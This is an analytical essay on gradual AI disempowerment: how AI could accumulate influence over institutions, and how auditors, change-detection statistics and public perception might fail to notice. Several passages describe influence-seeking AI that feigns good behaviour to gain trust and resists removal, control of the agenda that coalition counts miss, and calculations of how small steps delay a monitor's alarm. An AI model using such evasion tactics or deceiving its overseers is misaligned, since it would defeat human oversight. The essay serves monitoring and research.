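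It may be possible to escape this cycle, because some measurements don't depend on the institution being examined. For example, surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of a crime can expose a police force that hides its failures. This works as long as the people who run the survey are independent and someone acts on what they find. Christiano would probably reply that in a sufficiently automated society, AI would design the survey too. But his story requires nearly every independent check to fail in the same way, and he doesn't estimate how likely that is.

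The story about influence adds AI systems that want influence for themselves. Developers train AI by keeping behavior that scores well, and such a system would have every reason to score well. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce these systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would do so by default. Early on, these systems would earn money for their owners and give sensible advice. If people responded by trusting the systems that seemed nicest, seeming nice would become the best strategy for a system that wanted power.

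Good supervision could even make people less prepared. An AI occasionally fails badly enough to expose itself, for example by taking a company's money. If supervisors catch these failures while they are small, society may never have a medium-sized disaster that would persuade it to pay for stronger measures. Christiano expects people to understand the general danger by then, but they would still find it hard to say how large it was, and reducing it might be expensive.

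In this scenario, influence grows gradually, but the end can be sudden. At some point, people would no longer be able to recover if many automated systems failed together. Systems that had behaved well to gain trust would then have less reason to continue, and they might stop during a war or a major cyberattack. People could also lose control without violence, if generals gave an order that nobody carried out and their orders to deal with the disobedience were ignored too. Until then, anyone who judged these systems by their results would have seen years of improving service.

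### When each recovery is incomplete

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has a broader worry, which includes hacking, propaganda, surveillance and unemployment. Her paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is the possibility of a sudden, large event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She uses "decisive" to mean sudden, but an AI could gain decisive power slowly.

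She illustrates accumulative risk with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated videos have made sensible public debate almost impossible, and criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids. Citizens watch what they say because they are under surveillance. A healthy society could cope with any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to deal with. People who don't trust the news are unlikely to follow official advice during a blackout, for example.

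Her diagram of how the risk grows is a zigzag, because society partly recovers after some of the shocks. After each recovery, people could reasonably say that the system had worked, since the power came back on and the hackers went to prison. They would have to compare the fifth recovery with the first to notice that society had come back a little weaker each time.

Kasirzadeh compares this process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor. But much of the carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so emissions add up. Institutions can recover from damage, and a bank that survives a cyberattack often has better security the following year. Her hypothesis therefore holds only if the damage from one shock lasts until the next. This seems more likely for public trust than for computer security. Her scenario is meant to illustrate the possibility, so we can't use it to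 estimate how often this would happen.

Even if she is right, her hypothesis supports the claim that small harms can add up to something irreversible, not that small gains in influence can. A society might collapse irreversibly without an AI or anyone else gaining decisive power over it.

### "Wouldn't humans notice?"

Economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these institutions need people. This need is easy to overlook because it has always been there. In the United States, pay for work has made up around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms sell to people who earned their money by working for firms, and governments want citizens who are healthy and educated enough to pay taxes.

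If AI did most of the work, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits. They would then have less reason to look after their citizens, even if elections continued. States funded by oil are a partial precedent, since they can give less attention to the people they govern. Norway is an encouraging exception because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions can apparently survive when a government needs its citizens somewhat less, though Norway still depends on its people for most of its work.

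Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between absolute and relative disempowerment. In the absolute case, people struggle to afford land, energy and other basics because AI-run businesses outbid them, and nobody would overlook that. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever while they make a shrinking share of the decisions. An economist looking at growth figures, or a citizen looking at his bank balance, would see nothing wrong. Kulveit and colleagues compare this case to that of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more expressive than ever, with modern tools and wider audiences, but have little influence in the states around them.

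They also consider the objection that humans would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. Their answer is "Not necessarily," but the reason they emphasise mostly explains why people would fail to stop it, rather than why they would fail to notice. People might ask the state to protect human jobs, but companies that gain from replacing workers would use their money to influence both the state and public opinion, and every success would leave them with more money to do it again.

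Measures that help people can also weaken their position. If the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can buy food, but the government no longer depends on their taxes, so they have less to bargain with if it later stops serving them. Regulating culture to protect people from manipulative AI has a similar drawback, since it gives the state more power over what its citizens hear. This seems to be the most original part of the paper, because it explains how people could see a problem, respond sensibly and still end up with less influence.

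One historical example in "Gradual Disempowerment" supports a weaker conclusion than the paper draws. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes. This delayed regulation, but many governments eventually restricted smoking and tobacco advertising. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the campaigners won because doctors, voters and legislators still mattered, and that AI might change this. That may be so, but the argument then depends on people losing influence in most institutions at about the same time, so that they can't use one to correct the others.

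### Where the accumulation could stop

Growth that feeds on itself can still level off. Let *s* be the share of important decisions that AI settles. Each quarter AI gains a fraction *g* of its existing share, though less as fewer decisions remain to be taken over, and people take back a fraction *c* of that share. The change in one quarter is

*gs*(1 − *s*) − *cs*

If *g* is 10% and *c* is 4%, AI's share rises to 60% and stays there, because at that point people take back as much as AI gains. If *c* is instead 10% or more, the share shrinks towards zero.

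Now suppose people get worse at taking decisions back as they make fewer of them. If this ability declines in proportion to the human share, *c* becomes *c*(1 − *s*), and the quarterly change in AI's share becomes (*g* − *c*)*s*(1 − *s*). With the same starting numbers, AI's share keeps growing towards 100%.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. Optimists expect people to correct AI about as well when it settles half of all decisions as when it settles a few. Kulveit and colleagues expect people's ability to correct AI to disappear along with their influence. Early on it would be very hard to tell who was right, because when AI settles 1% of decisions, its share grows by about 0.06 percentage points a quarter in both versions.

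An institution may also lose control at lower levels without losing it at the top. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably. A ministry may no longer understand how its specifications get written and still get the roads it wants at an acceptable price. Parliament may not follow any of the tenders and still be able to abolish the whole system. Even a thousand such minor losses would not give the AI decisive power unless they also weakened parliament, which they might do if parliament relied on the same AI for its information about the roads.

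Chin and colleagues also argue that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, since enough disruption can keep people from achieving their goals. This fits Kasirzadeh's scenario and is another reason not to treat every loss of human influence as a gain for an AI.

The versions of the argument also differ in whether anyone has to want the result. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists intent separately from how quickly people lose control, and a slow loss can be deliberate. Salami tactics are deliberate, and so is the behaviour of Christiano's influence-seeking systems. Kahn's small decisions, Christiano's story about targets, Kasirzadeh's accumulating shocks, Kulveit's gradual disempowerment and the erosion that Hendrycks and colleagues describe can all happen even if no AI seeks power.

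In the versions without intent, the early steps are easier to believe because they rely on convenience and competition, which are everywhere. It is harder to see why people could never reverse the process. An AI that wants nothing for itself has no reason to resist a parliament that decides to remove it. Something else would have to make removal impossible, such as people's dependence on the AI's work or the threat from a rival country that kept its own AI. An AI that seeks power would resist removal, but anyone who argues for that version has to show that such systems exist and that people would fail to find them in time.

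With enough delegation, this difference might matter less. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a world that had handed its work to 100 billion AI employees. People who wanted to undo this would have no other workforce, and the AI employees would be powerful enough to stop them. By then, he said, almost none of the "people" doing anything in the world would want the change undone.

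Small steps can give AI decisive power only if its gains in many separate places combine, people's ability to take decisions back weakens as those gains grow, and no group outside AI's influence is strong enough to reverse the result. The last condition is demanding, because one large country that kept its ministries and army in human hands might be strong enough to do so. Christiano expects that some states would put on the brakes and then rapidly fall behind economically and militarily. If he is wrong about how far behind they would fall, those states could still help the others recover.

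## Measuring a slow shift of power, and how long it can go undetected

No government keeps a record of its decisions that would show AI's growing share of them. People who want to detect that growth have to choose something they can count, and keep counting until a real rise stands out from ordinary variation. How long that takes depends a great deal on whether they look at each step or at the running total.

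### Counting the groups that can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation, propose counting coalitions. Their model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose members, if they agree, settle the outcome whatever the others want. It is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. On a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition. Any four are also decisive, but not minimal, because they would still have a majority if one left.

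The model has three measurements. The distribution of decisive coalitions is which of the possible groups have the power to decide. The size of the minimal coalitions is the number of members needed to make a decision, and their composition is how many of those members are human and how many are AI. These measurements apply to both company boards and cabinets, so a researcher could compare institutions or check whether humans are losing power in one institution at an increasing rate.

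In the model, AI can reduce people's collective power in three ways. People may lose their places in the decision, AI systems may gain places, or AI may control the agenda by shaping which options reach the people who decide.

Suppose a committee of five humans approves contracts by a majority of all its members, and the government adds AI members one at a time.

| AI members | Votes needed | Minimal decisive coalitions | All-human ones |
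|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 35 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 56 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 126 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 210 | 0 |

Each row adds one seat. With three or four AIs on the committee, the humans can still pass something without an AI's vote, but only if all five agree. When the fifth AI joins, the humans can't pass anything by themselves, since they have five votes and need six. The AIs also have five votes, so they can't pass anything alone until a sixth joins.

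With five humans and five AIs on the committee, each side can block the other, but the humans can't remove the AI members if the AIs vote together. The humans therefore lose the power to reverse the change inside the committee one seat before the AIs gain the power to run it. A parliament could still abolish the committee, so the AIs would not have decisive power over the country.

The coalition numbers give little warning when the fifth AI joins and the humans can no longer win a vote without an AI. The all-human share of minimal coalitions drops from 100% to 33% when the first AI joins, although the humans outnumber it five to one. When the fifth joins, the share drops from 0.8% to zero, which would hardly show on a graph. The average human share of a minimal coalition falls from 56% to 50%, much like the falls before it. A more useful number might be how many humans can dissent before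 the rest need an AI's vote. It is two at the start, one when there are one or two AIs, and zero when there are three or four.

All of this describes what members could do if they agreed. In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, the sociologist James Coleman (1968) examined the power that decision rules give to groups, and regarded such an analysis as a useful input to predictions of behaviour but not a basis for them. Humans on committees often disagree. If the five humans split three to two, the three win on the original committee, but once a single AI joins they need its vote. Two AIs that vote together can give victory to either side. With two of the seven seats, they would therefore settle every contract on which the humans split three to two, even though the table still lists five all-human coalitions.

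The formal end state of the erosion in Moon and Boudreaux's model is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. They want people to monitor how far an institution is from that point. Counting minimal decisive coalitions isn't enough to recognise it, because a jury that has to be unanimous also has only one, made up of all the jurors, and nobody has taken any power from them. An observer would also have to look at who is in the coalition and who is shut out.

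A group can reach a dictatorship entirely by consent, as *The Politics of Collective Principals* (Anesi and Buisseret, 2022) shows in a model. The group's members jointly make offers to someone working for them, and they can also change the rules by which they choose those offers. In every equilibrium, the coalitions with the power to decide choose to concentrate authority permanently, until one person decides alone. The model includes no AI, and the last decider is a member of the original group, so we can't use it to estimate how likely the RAND end state is.

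### Power without a vote

Moon and Boudreaux's measurements are least able to detect an AI controlling the agenda, because nobody's seat or vote has to change. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this route "practically invisible" because people never learn about the options an AI has left out.

An AI can also gain influence openly by setting the agenda. Suppose five humans divide a budget of 100 among their five districts by majority vote, starting with 20 each. An AI has no vote but drafts every proposal, and it favours spending on a central computer system. It first proposes 25 each for districts A, B and C, nothing for D and E, and 25 for the computers. A, B and C vote yes. It next proposes 26 for C, 5 each for D and E, nothing for A and B, and 64 for the computers. C, D and E vote yes because each gets more than before. Finally, it proposes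 1 each for A and B, 6 for D, nothing for C and E, and 92 for the computers. A, B and D vote yes for the same reason.

A human majority approved every change, and all ten minimal coalitions still consist of three humans. The members could have avoided this by looking ahead, but only if they could also commit to refusing offers that would benefit them at the time. Writing their own proposals would be easier, since the AI's power in this example comes from being the only one who drafts them. An auditor should therefore count proposals as well as seats.

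Boudreaux suggests tracking how often humans override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether its authority covers one task or many. These figures would show some of what the coalitions miss. But an override rate is hard to interpret. If officials overrule the AI in 10% of cases one year and 2% the next, the AI may have improved, or the officials may have stopped reading. The rate also doesn't account for good bids that never reached the shortlist. A ministry could test for this by giving a separate team all the bids in a random sample of tenders and counting how often the team's choice was missing from the AI's list. The test needs people who can still evaluate bids without the AI, and Moon and Boudreaux recommend keeping such expertise.

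They also recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for areas like democratic government and military applications. A minimum could keep the fifth AI off the contracts committee, but it would not limit the influence of the AI that drafts the budget. Albania's procurement commission could likewise meet the minimum while relying on Diella for its information. RAND's researchers are now developing "agency audits", meant to assess how a new AI model would affect human decision-making when people deploy it. To be useful in Albania, an audit would have to cover how the commission's information is chosen as well as how the commission votes.

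### Waiting for the alarm

Even a good measurement goes up and down for reasons unrelated to any trend. Suppose an auditor estimates every week how much an AI's influence over contracts rose. Let *d* be the true weekly step and *s* the typical size of the random variation in her estimates. If *d* is much smaller than *s*, she learns almost nothing from one estimate and has to combine many. If she raises the alarm after two high readings, she will often be wrong and people will stop listening, but she may be too late if she waits until she is certain.

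Statisticians call this problem sequential change detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of the field, treats the trade-off between false alarms and delay as its central problem. One widely used method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, published by Page in 1954. Suppose *s* and *d* both equal 1, so that a unit of influence is the size of the typical variation. Each week the auditor subtracts 0.5 from her estimate and adds the result to a score. While the AI's influence is steady, her estimates average zero and the score tends to fall by 0.5 a week. Once the AI starts gaining a unit a week, the score tends to rise by 0.5 a week. She raises the alarm when the score passes a threshold.

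She also never lets the score go below zero. *Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection* (2026), a paper on checking quantum systems, explains that without this rule the method still looks excellent if the change comes at the very beginning, but its delay in detecting a later change has no limit. This is because the score sinks further during every quiet week and has to climb all the way back. An AI that had behaved well for ten years could then gain influence unnoticed while the score recovered from ten years of decline.

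In 1971 Lorden proved that when false alarms are very rare, no method with the same rate of false alarms can do substantially better than CUSUM in the worst case. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), later work proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure, at least for independent readings. Lorden's worst case assumes that everything the auditor saw before the change was as unhelpful as possible. This seems reasonable for an AI that chooses when to begin, though it is arguably too pessimistic.

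The delay is roughly the height of the threshold divided by the speed at which the score climbs, as *Reinforcement Learning Design for Quickest Change Detection* (2024) explains. If *T* is the average number of weeks between false alarms, the threshold is about ln(*T*), the natural logarithm of *T*, by the calculation in *First-order optimal sequential subspace change-point detection* (2018). With normally distributed variation, and a score scaled to measure the strength of the evidence, the climb is *d*²/2*s*² a week. The alarm therefore comes after about

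2*s*² ln(*T*)/*d*²

weeks. The AI gains *d* in each of them, so by the time of the alarm it has gained about

2*s*² ln(*T*)/*d*

Because *d* is in the denominator, an AI that takes smaller steps gains more influence before anyone notices.

Suppose the auditor accepts one false alarm every 10,000 weeks for each office. A team watching 190 offices would then have about one false alarm a year. With *s* = 1 and steps of 1, the alarm comes after about 18 weeks, when the AI has gained 18 units. With steps of 0.25, it comes after about 295 weeks, when the AI has gained 74. Accepting a hundred times as many false alarms, or one every 100 weeks, would only halve the delay.

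The delay also depends on how often someone takes a reading. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* gives an example in which a delay of 60 samples means two months with daily samples, but one second with 60 samples a second. If an audit office reported once a year on an AI that gained one unit a year, the 18 weeks would become 18 years.

All these figures are illustrative, and they come from first-order formulas, which omit terms that are negligible only when false alarms are extremely rare. Those terms matter a lot here. With a standard correction for them, an AI that gains 1 unit a week sets off the alarm after about 15 weeks, with 15 units gained, and an AI that gains 0.25 units a week sets it off after about 153 weeks, with 38 units gained. The slower AI still gains two and a half times as much. If decisive power took 30 units, the auditor would, on average, catch the faster AI in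 time but the slower one too late.

Taking smaller steps benefits an AI only up to a point. For steps of 0.04, the first-order formula predicts an alarm after about 11,500 weeks, which is too long because a false alarm would occur every 10,000 weeks anyway. With the correction, an AI could expect to gain at most about 77 units before the alarm, by taking steps of about 0.03.

### When the auditor doesn't know what to look for

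The calculation so far assumes that the auditor knows how big the steps will be. An AI hiding its growth could exploit this by taking smaller steps. If the auditor has set up her method for steps of 1, she subtracts 0.5 every week, so steps of 0.25 leave the score drifting downwards. Only a chance run of high readings will then trigger the alarm. With the correction included, this takes about 520 weeks on average, and by then the AI has gained about 130 units. The auditor could instead estimate the step size from recent weeks, but as *Data-Adaptive Symmetric CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) points out, collecting those readings adds to the delay.

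She also may not know where to look, since a government has many offices and an AI might be gaining influence in only one. *Robustness of the N-CUSUM stopping rule in a Wiener disorder problem* (2014) analyses a method that keeps a separate score for each of *N* sources and raises the alarm when any score passes the threshold. If all the possible changes are the same size and false alarms are very rare, this method takes at most 2*s*² ln(*N*)/*d*² longer than the best possible one, in the notation used here. For 100 offices, that limit is about 9 weeks with steps of 1 and about 147 weeks with steps of 0.25. So the number of offices is a fairly small problem by itself, but a larger one when the steps are small.

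Scoring each office separately is a poor way to catch a change that happens in all of them at once. If 100 offices each hand the AI a quarter of a unit a week, and the random variation in each office's score is independent of the others, the average varies only a tenth as much as a single office's score. By the first-order formula, someone watching the average needs about 3 weeks to detect the shift, instead of the 295 needed when watching one office.

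This is encouraging for the case where no AI seeks influence and offices delegate for convenience. Nobody in a single office would see anything unusual for years, but someone who combined the offices' figures could see the shift within a month. For that to work, the offices would have to measure influence in the same way, and somebody would need the authority to collect the results. The average would hardly move if one AI were taking over a single ministry, so a government would need to watch each ministry as well as the average.

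### Comparing with a fixed starting point

The auditor can get a better answer by comparing the AI's influence each week with its level on a fixed date, rather than with its level the week before. She draws a fresh sample of contracts each week, estimates how far the AI's influence is above the fixed level, and tracks the running total of these estimates.

The CUSUM score already adds up the weekly steps, so it may not be obvious why this helps. When she adds up steps, she also adds up the errors in them. When she measures the total directly, each sample has its own error, unrelated to the one before. After *t* weeks the true difference from the starting point is *dt*, but the error is still about *s*. A week's reading therefore provides evidence of (*dt*)²/2*s*², which grows with the square of the time since the AI started. Added up, the evidence comes to about *d*²*t*³/6*s*². It reaches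 the threshold ln(*T*) after about

(6*s*² ln(*T*)/*d*²)^(1/3)

weeks.

With the same numbers as before, steps of 1 trigger an alarm after about 3.8 weeks, when the AI has gained 3.8 units. Steps of 0.25 trigger it after about 9.6 weeks, when the AI has gained only 2.4 units. Moving more slowly no longer helps the AI, because cutting its steps to an eighth of their size roughly halves what it gains before the alarm.

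The cube root agrees with more general work on gradual change. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021) establishes a lower bound on the detection delay when a signal keeps changing after it first appears. Applying the theory means calculating when the accumulated evidence reaches the threshold, and for a steady rise this gives the formula above. If a straight line is fitted to the readings instead, the time needed to be confident of its slope also grows with the two-thirds power of *s*/*d*. As with the formulas for steps, these results are most accurate when false alarms are very rare, so an alarm after four readings is only a rough estimate.

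Environmental scientists have experience detecting slow change. In *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998) calculated how many years of data it takes to detect a steady environmental trend. A trend of 5% per decade takes from about 10 years to more than 20 to detect, depending on how variable the data are and how closely each reading resembles the one before. Over 20 years, such a trend changes the quantity by about 10%. A fixed starting point makes slow change easier to detect, but detection may still take many years.

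### When the running total stops helping

Watching the running total works better than watching individual steps only if the errors in the total don't accumulate. Sampling errors don't, but real changes in a ministry can. A clerk leaves and the AI gets her work, or a new engineer arrives and takes some of it back, and each change lasts. The AI's influence then wanders even if nothing is pushing it in either direction. If these changes typically move the total by 1 unit a week, chance alone will move it by about 17 units (√295) in 295 weeks. Telling a trend from this wandering takes just as long with the running total as with the individual steps, so small steps again help the AI go undetected.

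In intermediate cases, fluctuations fade but take many years to do so. Many researchers think climate and river records behave this way, and Cohn and Lins (2005) considered what that would imply for trends in those records. If a dry decade tends to follow another dry decade, a long decline is weaker evidence of a lasting trend than an ordinary statistical test would suggest. The same would be true of ministries if fashions for and against automation tended to last for years.

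However, these calculations all test whether a trend exists, and a government may not need to prove that. An accidental gain of 17 units gives AI as much influence as a planned one. A ministry that had decided in advance to let AI settle at most 30% of its contracts could act when the share reached 30%, without knowing whether anyone had planned the increase. It would only have to measure the current share accurately. Some laws limit accumulated change in this way.

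A limit of this kind still needs a constant definition. Climate Data Guide's *Trend Analysis* warns that a change in instruments or in the mix of observations can produce a false trend. Similarly, if a ministry stopped counting the AI's draft specifications as decisions, the AI's measured influence would drop even if its real influence had not. *Trend Analysis* also notes that the record of global surface temperature since 1850 shows long-term warming but contains stretches of 10 to 15 years in which temperatures fell. So even with a constant definition, a few flat years would be weak evidence that the AI's influence had stopped growing.

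The auditor also has to keep the same starting point. If she moves it forward every week, the running total is only that week's step. Suppose she moves it every four weeks, because her monthly report compares each week with the end of the previous month. Even if she knows each new starting level exactly and carries her evidence over from month to month, she will catch an AI that takes steps of 0.25 only after it has gained about 10 units, and one that takes steps of 0.05 only after it has gained about 49. With a fixed starting point, she would have caught the slower AI at about 1.4 units.

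## Whether people notice gradual change, including change caused by AI

The auditor in these calculations records a reading every week. Most of the people who would have to notice an AI's growing influence, such as officials, customers and voters, instead judge by what seems normal to them, and a slow change may shift their idea of normal.

### Approving a lie that grows

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, asked 76 people, most of them students, to act as auditors. Participants looked at pictures of a jar of pennies and approved or rejected estimates of how much money it held. The jar always held about $10. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. Half saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, followed by a jump to $14. The other half saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round until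 they reached $14. In the last six rounds, both groups judged the same inflated estimates. People who had seen the slow rise approved 52% of these estimates, compared with 24% for people who had seen the jump.

Participants may have knowingly approved false estimates, because doing so could earn them money. They were paid 4% of each estimate they approved, with a one-in-ten chance of a check that would cost them $5 if the estimate was too far off. Approving a false $14 estimate therefore earned them 56 cents, against an average penalty of 50 cents.

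A second experiment, with 74 people, examined what participants believed. After twelve rounds of approving or rejecting, they estimated the amount of money themselves and earned nothing if they were off by more than 10%. The average estimate was $11.14 among those who had seen the slow rise and $10.23 among those who had seen the jump. The slow rise had apparently shifted people's own judgement by about a dollar, but their average estimate was still well below the $14 that many of them had just approved.

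These numbers are now weak evidence. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors report on the data behind their joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper. The replication did not confirm the original result, and he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He also reported that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had access to the raw data.

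A failed replication means that anyone who claims people are bad at spotting slow changes needs other evidence, but it doesn't prove that people are good at it. Related experiments disagree. Big Think quotes researchers who let people cheat on a series of problems. When the reward for cheating rose gradually, 60% cheated in the final round, for $2.50 a problem. Among people who had no chance to cheat in the earlier rounds, only about 30% did. But *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports four experiments in which severe corruption was more likely when people had the opportunity straight away than when they had first engaged in minor corruption. Both sets of experiments concern people's own misconduct, where nobody has to detect anything, so they are only indirect evidence about auditors.

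### Forgetting what used to be normal

There is better evidence about the weather. Moore, Obradovich and Lehner (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, used more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States to find out which temperatures people thought worth mentioning. People post about the weather when it is unusual for the place and season, but they stop mentioning the same unusual temperatures if they return year after year. From how quickly the posts declined, the researchers estimated that people base their idea of normal weather on the past two to eight years, as PreventionWeb's *USA* explains.

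A short memory like this can hide a large change. Suppose a town warms by 0.03°C a year, and its people compare each year with the average of the years from two to eight years earlier. The middle of that period is five years ago, so the present always seems about 0.15°C warmer than normal, which is too little to feel. After eighty years the town has warmed by 2.4°C, but the difference people notice is no larger, because the average they compare against has risen too. Using climate projections, Moore and colleagues found that warming measured against this kind of moving average would be hard to distinguish from zero throughout the 21st century.

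Their posts also suggested that people still felt worse in extreme temperatures after they had stopped mentioning them. An official could likewise find her job less satisfying every year without connecting this to the decisions that no longer come to her.

The study does not show that people fail to realise the climate is changing. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* notes that the study didn't measure the effect on people's views about climate change, which also depend on their politics and on how far they think scientists agree. People did notice global warming, even though it was gradual, because weather stations had recorded temperatures for more than a century and so nobody had to rely on memory.

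In *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation in his field takes the fish stocks at the start of its careers as the natural state and measures decline from there. Stocks are smaller by the time the next generation takes over, so its baseline is lower. Pauly recommended treating old anecdotes as data. One came from a colleague's grandfather, who in the 1920s was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that kept getting tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden.

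In Pauly's account, the memory of earlier conditions is lost as the people who remember them retire, even if nobody forgets anything. For a ministry that uses AI, this may be a bigger problem than forgetting. A memory of about five years is quite long compared with how fast AI has spread, so an official who was evaluating bids in 2021 can easily remember doing it without AI. But for someone who joins the ministry in 2027, an AI may have ranked the bids for as long as she has worked there. If she later worries about its influence, she will probably compare it with the influence it had on her first day.

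### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

Experiments with AI writing assistants test a situation closer to the Albanian commission's, since the assistant supplies material and a person decides what to do with it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others received suggestions for continuing their sentences from a language model, which the experimenters had instructed to praise social media for half of this group and criticise it for the other half.

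People who wrote with an assistant favourable to social media were about twice as likely to argue that it was good for society as those who wrote without help. The critical assistant had an equally strong effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written without help.

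Laziness explains some of the effect on the posts. Participants were paid $1.50 for the task, and those who finished in under 160 seconds followed the assistant's opinion most. But those who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences also followed it. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% wholly from the assistant.

Few participants noticed the assistant's slant. Only 10% of those whose existing views it supported said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those it contradicted. More than half of the second group still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Participants were also poor at judging the assistant's effect on them. About a third of those who agreed with it thought it had influenced their argument, compared with a fifth of those who disagreed.

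The experimenters had not asked for people's opinions beforehand, because stating an opinion might have made them stick to it. Instead they asked afterwards what participants used to think. The assistant also affected these answers, by 14% of a standard deviation. Since the experimenters had assigned people to the groups at random, the groups' earlier opinions should have been about the same. Some participants had apparently changed their memory of their earlier opinions within a few minutes.

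The favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and it would be unfair to blame the participants for missing an effect that small. If opinions follow a normal distribution, a random person who had used the assistant would have a more favourable opinion of social media than a random person who had written without help only about 56% of the time. Nobody can learn much from one such comparison, and a participant couldn't make even one, because she never saw the post she would have written without the assistant. But a researcher with about 320 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard.

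In a later, larger study, participants' opinions again moved towards the AI assistant's, and most participants were unaware of it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people and published the results in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. They preregistered both experiments, committing to their methods before collecting the data. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and whether people with felony convictions should be allowed to vote.

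People can be influenced in this way even when they think about every suggestion. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant showed them. The AI drafting budget proposals had the same power over its committee. A writer who rejects every suggestion she dislikes will still leave out of her post the arguments the assistant never raised. The researchers caution that their evidence is not strictly causal and that the effect may depend on using an assistant with opinions.

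Most of this is evidence about hidden influence, and we can learn little from it about gradual influence. In the experiment on social media, the posts leaned toward the assistant's view from the first sentence, and the whole task took about six minutes. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment that comes closer to a slow change. On each of 300 trials, people decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. Working with the AI also made their own judgements more biased. Participants knew each time they changed an answer, but they would have had to keep a tally to find out that their judgement was drifting.

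In all these experiments, the AI had no purpose of its own that anyone could detect. The experimenters gave the writing assistants their slant, and the AI that judged faces learned its bias from the human answers it was trained on. The results therefore show how much influence an AI could have without people noticing, but not whether any AI would try to get it.

### People who know and don't mind

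In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested something close to whether people reject an AI's influence once somebody points it out. In the study, 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about political issues with and without AI help, and 11,091 others read the paragraphs without knowing which were which. When writers used AI, readers saw them as more opinionated, competent and positive, and took them for members of more privileged groups.

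The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted version, even after the researchers pointed them out. The researchers then used their data to train a reward model, a program that scores an AI's answers so that developers can steer it towards better ones. This reduced the distortions people objected to, but also made people less willing to accept the text. Another 8,798 readers trusted AI-assisted writers more and found AI writing more persuasive when it distorted more.

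People in this experiment noticed the influence and disliked parts of it, but kept it because they liked the paragraph. A company that sells writing assistants would have little commercial reason to fix this, since its customers would like the repaired assistant less. A ministry told that its AI had taken over most of the drafting might likewise accept the change if the drafts were good.

People may also see what an AI is doing without recognising it as influence. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites research in which users perceived some manipulative chatbot behaviour as ordinary assistance. This would be hard to correct by giving people more information about the chatbot, because they have already seen the behaviour and mistaken it for help.

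### A million and a half conversations

Experiments last minutes, so we learn little from them about how people treat an AI they use every day. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI to examine 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, the AI assistant made by the American company Anthropic, during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with Claude's, or lead them to act against their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because they usually couldn't tell from a conversation what the user's values were or what the user did next.

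Severe cases were rare. In the most common kind, Claude might seriously distort someone's beliefs, which occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software development, which accounted for around 40% of all use. In typical cases, people asked Claude whether a partner was abusive and accepted its verdict, or asked what to write to someone and sent the answer unchanged.

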